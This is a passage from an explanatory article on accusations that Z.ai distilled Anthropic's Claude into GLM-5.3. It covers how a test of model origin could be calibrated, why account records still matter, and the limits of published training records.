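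Anthropic's example this time was Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and its model GLM-5.3. The Tribune mentions one outside assessment of GLM-5.3, in which the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence judged it the most capable open-weights model for cyber attacks so far. The center did not test where the model learned these abilities.

GLM-5.3 would be a good candidate for a test of origin because anyone can download its weights, so no court has to order access. Researchers could apply Rawat and colleagues' test with an earlier GLM model as the reference, but they would first need known copies of Claude to calibrate it. Anthropic could make these itself. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes distilling the company's own models into students that share a starting point, to see how much extra skill in cyber attacks the students gain from the teacher's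 exact reasoning. Students like these could also serve as known copies for calibration.

### What a test of the models would add

Even a reliable test wouldn't replace the account records. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objects to how these companies got their data, through fraudulent accounts and in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. A high score could show that a model had learned from Claude's answers, but not whether its maker got them through a fraudulent account, from a reseller or from public web pages. The account records help answer that question but don't show how much the model learned, so the evidence would be stronger with both.

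*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat that the accusers describe before adopting new restrictions. Computer Weekly points out that authors, publishers and musicians have accused the same American developers of using their work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, which concerned more than seven million pirated books.

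The press reports include little from the accused companies. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about the October statement, according to The Straits Times, and Computer Weekly's article on the February accusations quotes no reply from the companies. The lack of quoted replies is not evidence of guilt. An accused company could try to prove its innocence by publishing a record of its training, with intermediate versions of the model and the data used at each step. But Liu and colleagues cite work showing that someone can forge such a record with fewer resources than the original training required. Even a genuine record, which would list the training text, might not show who or what wrote it.
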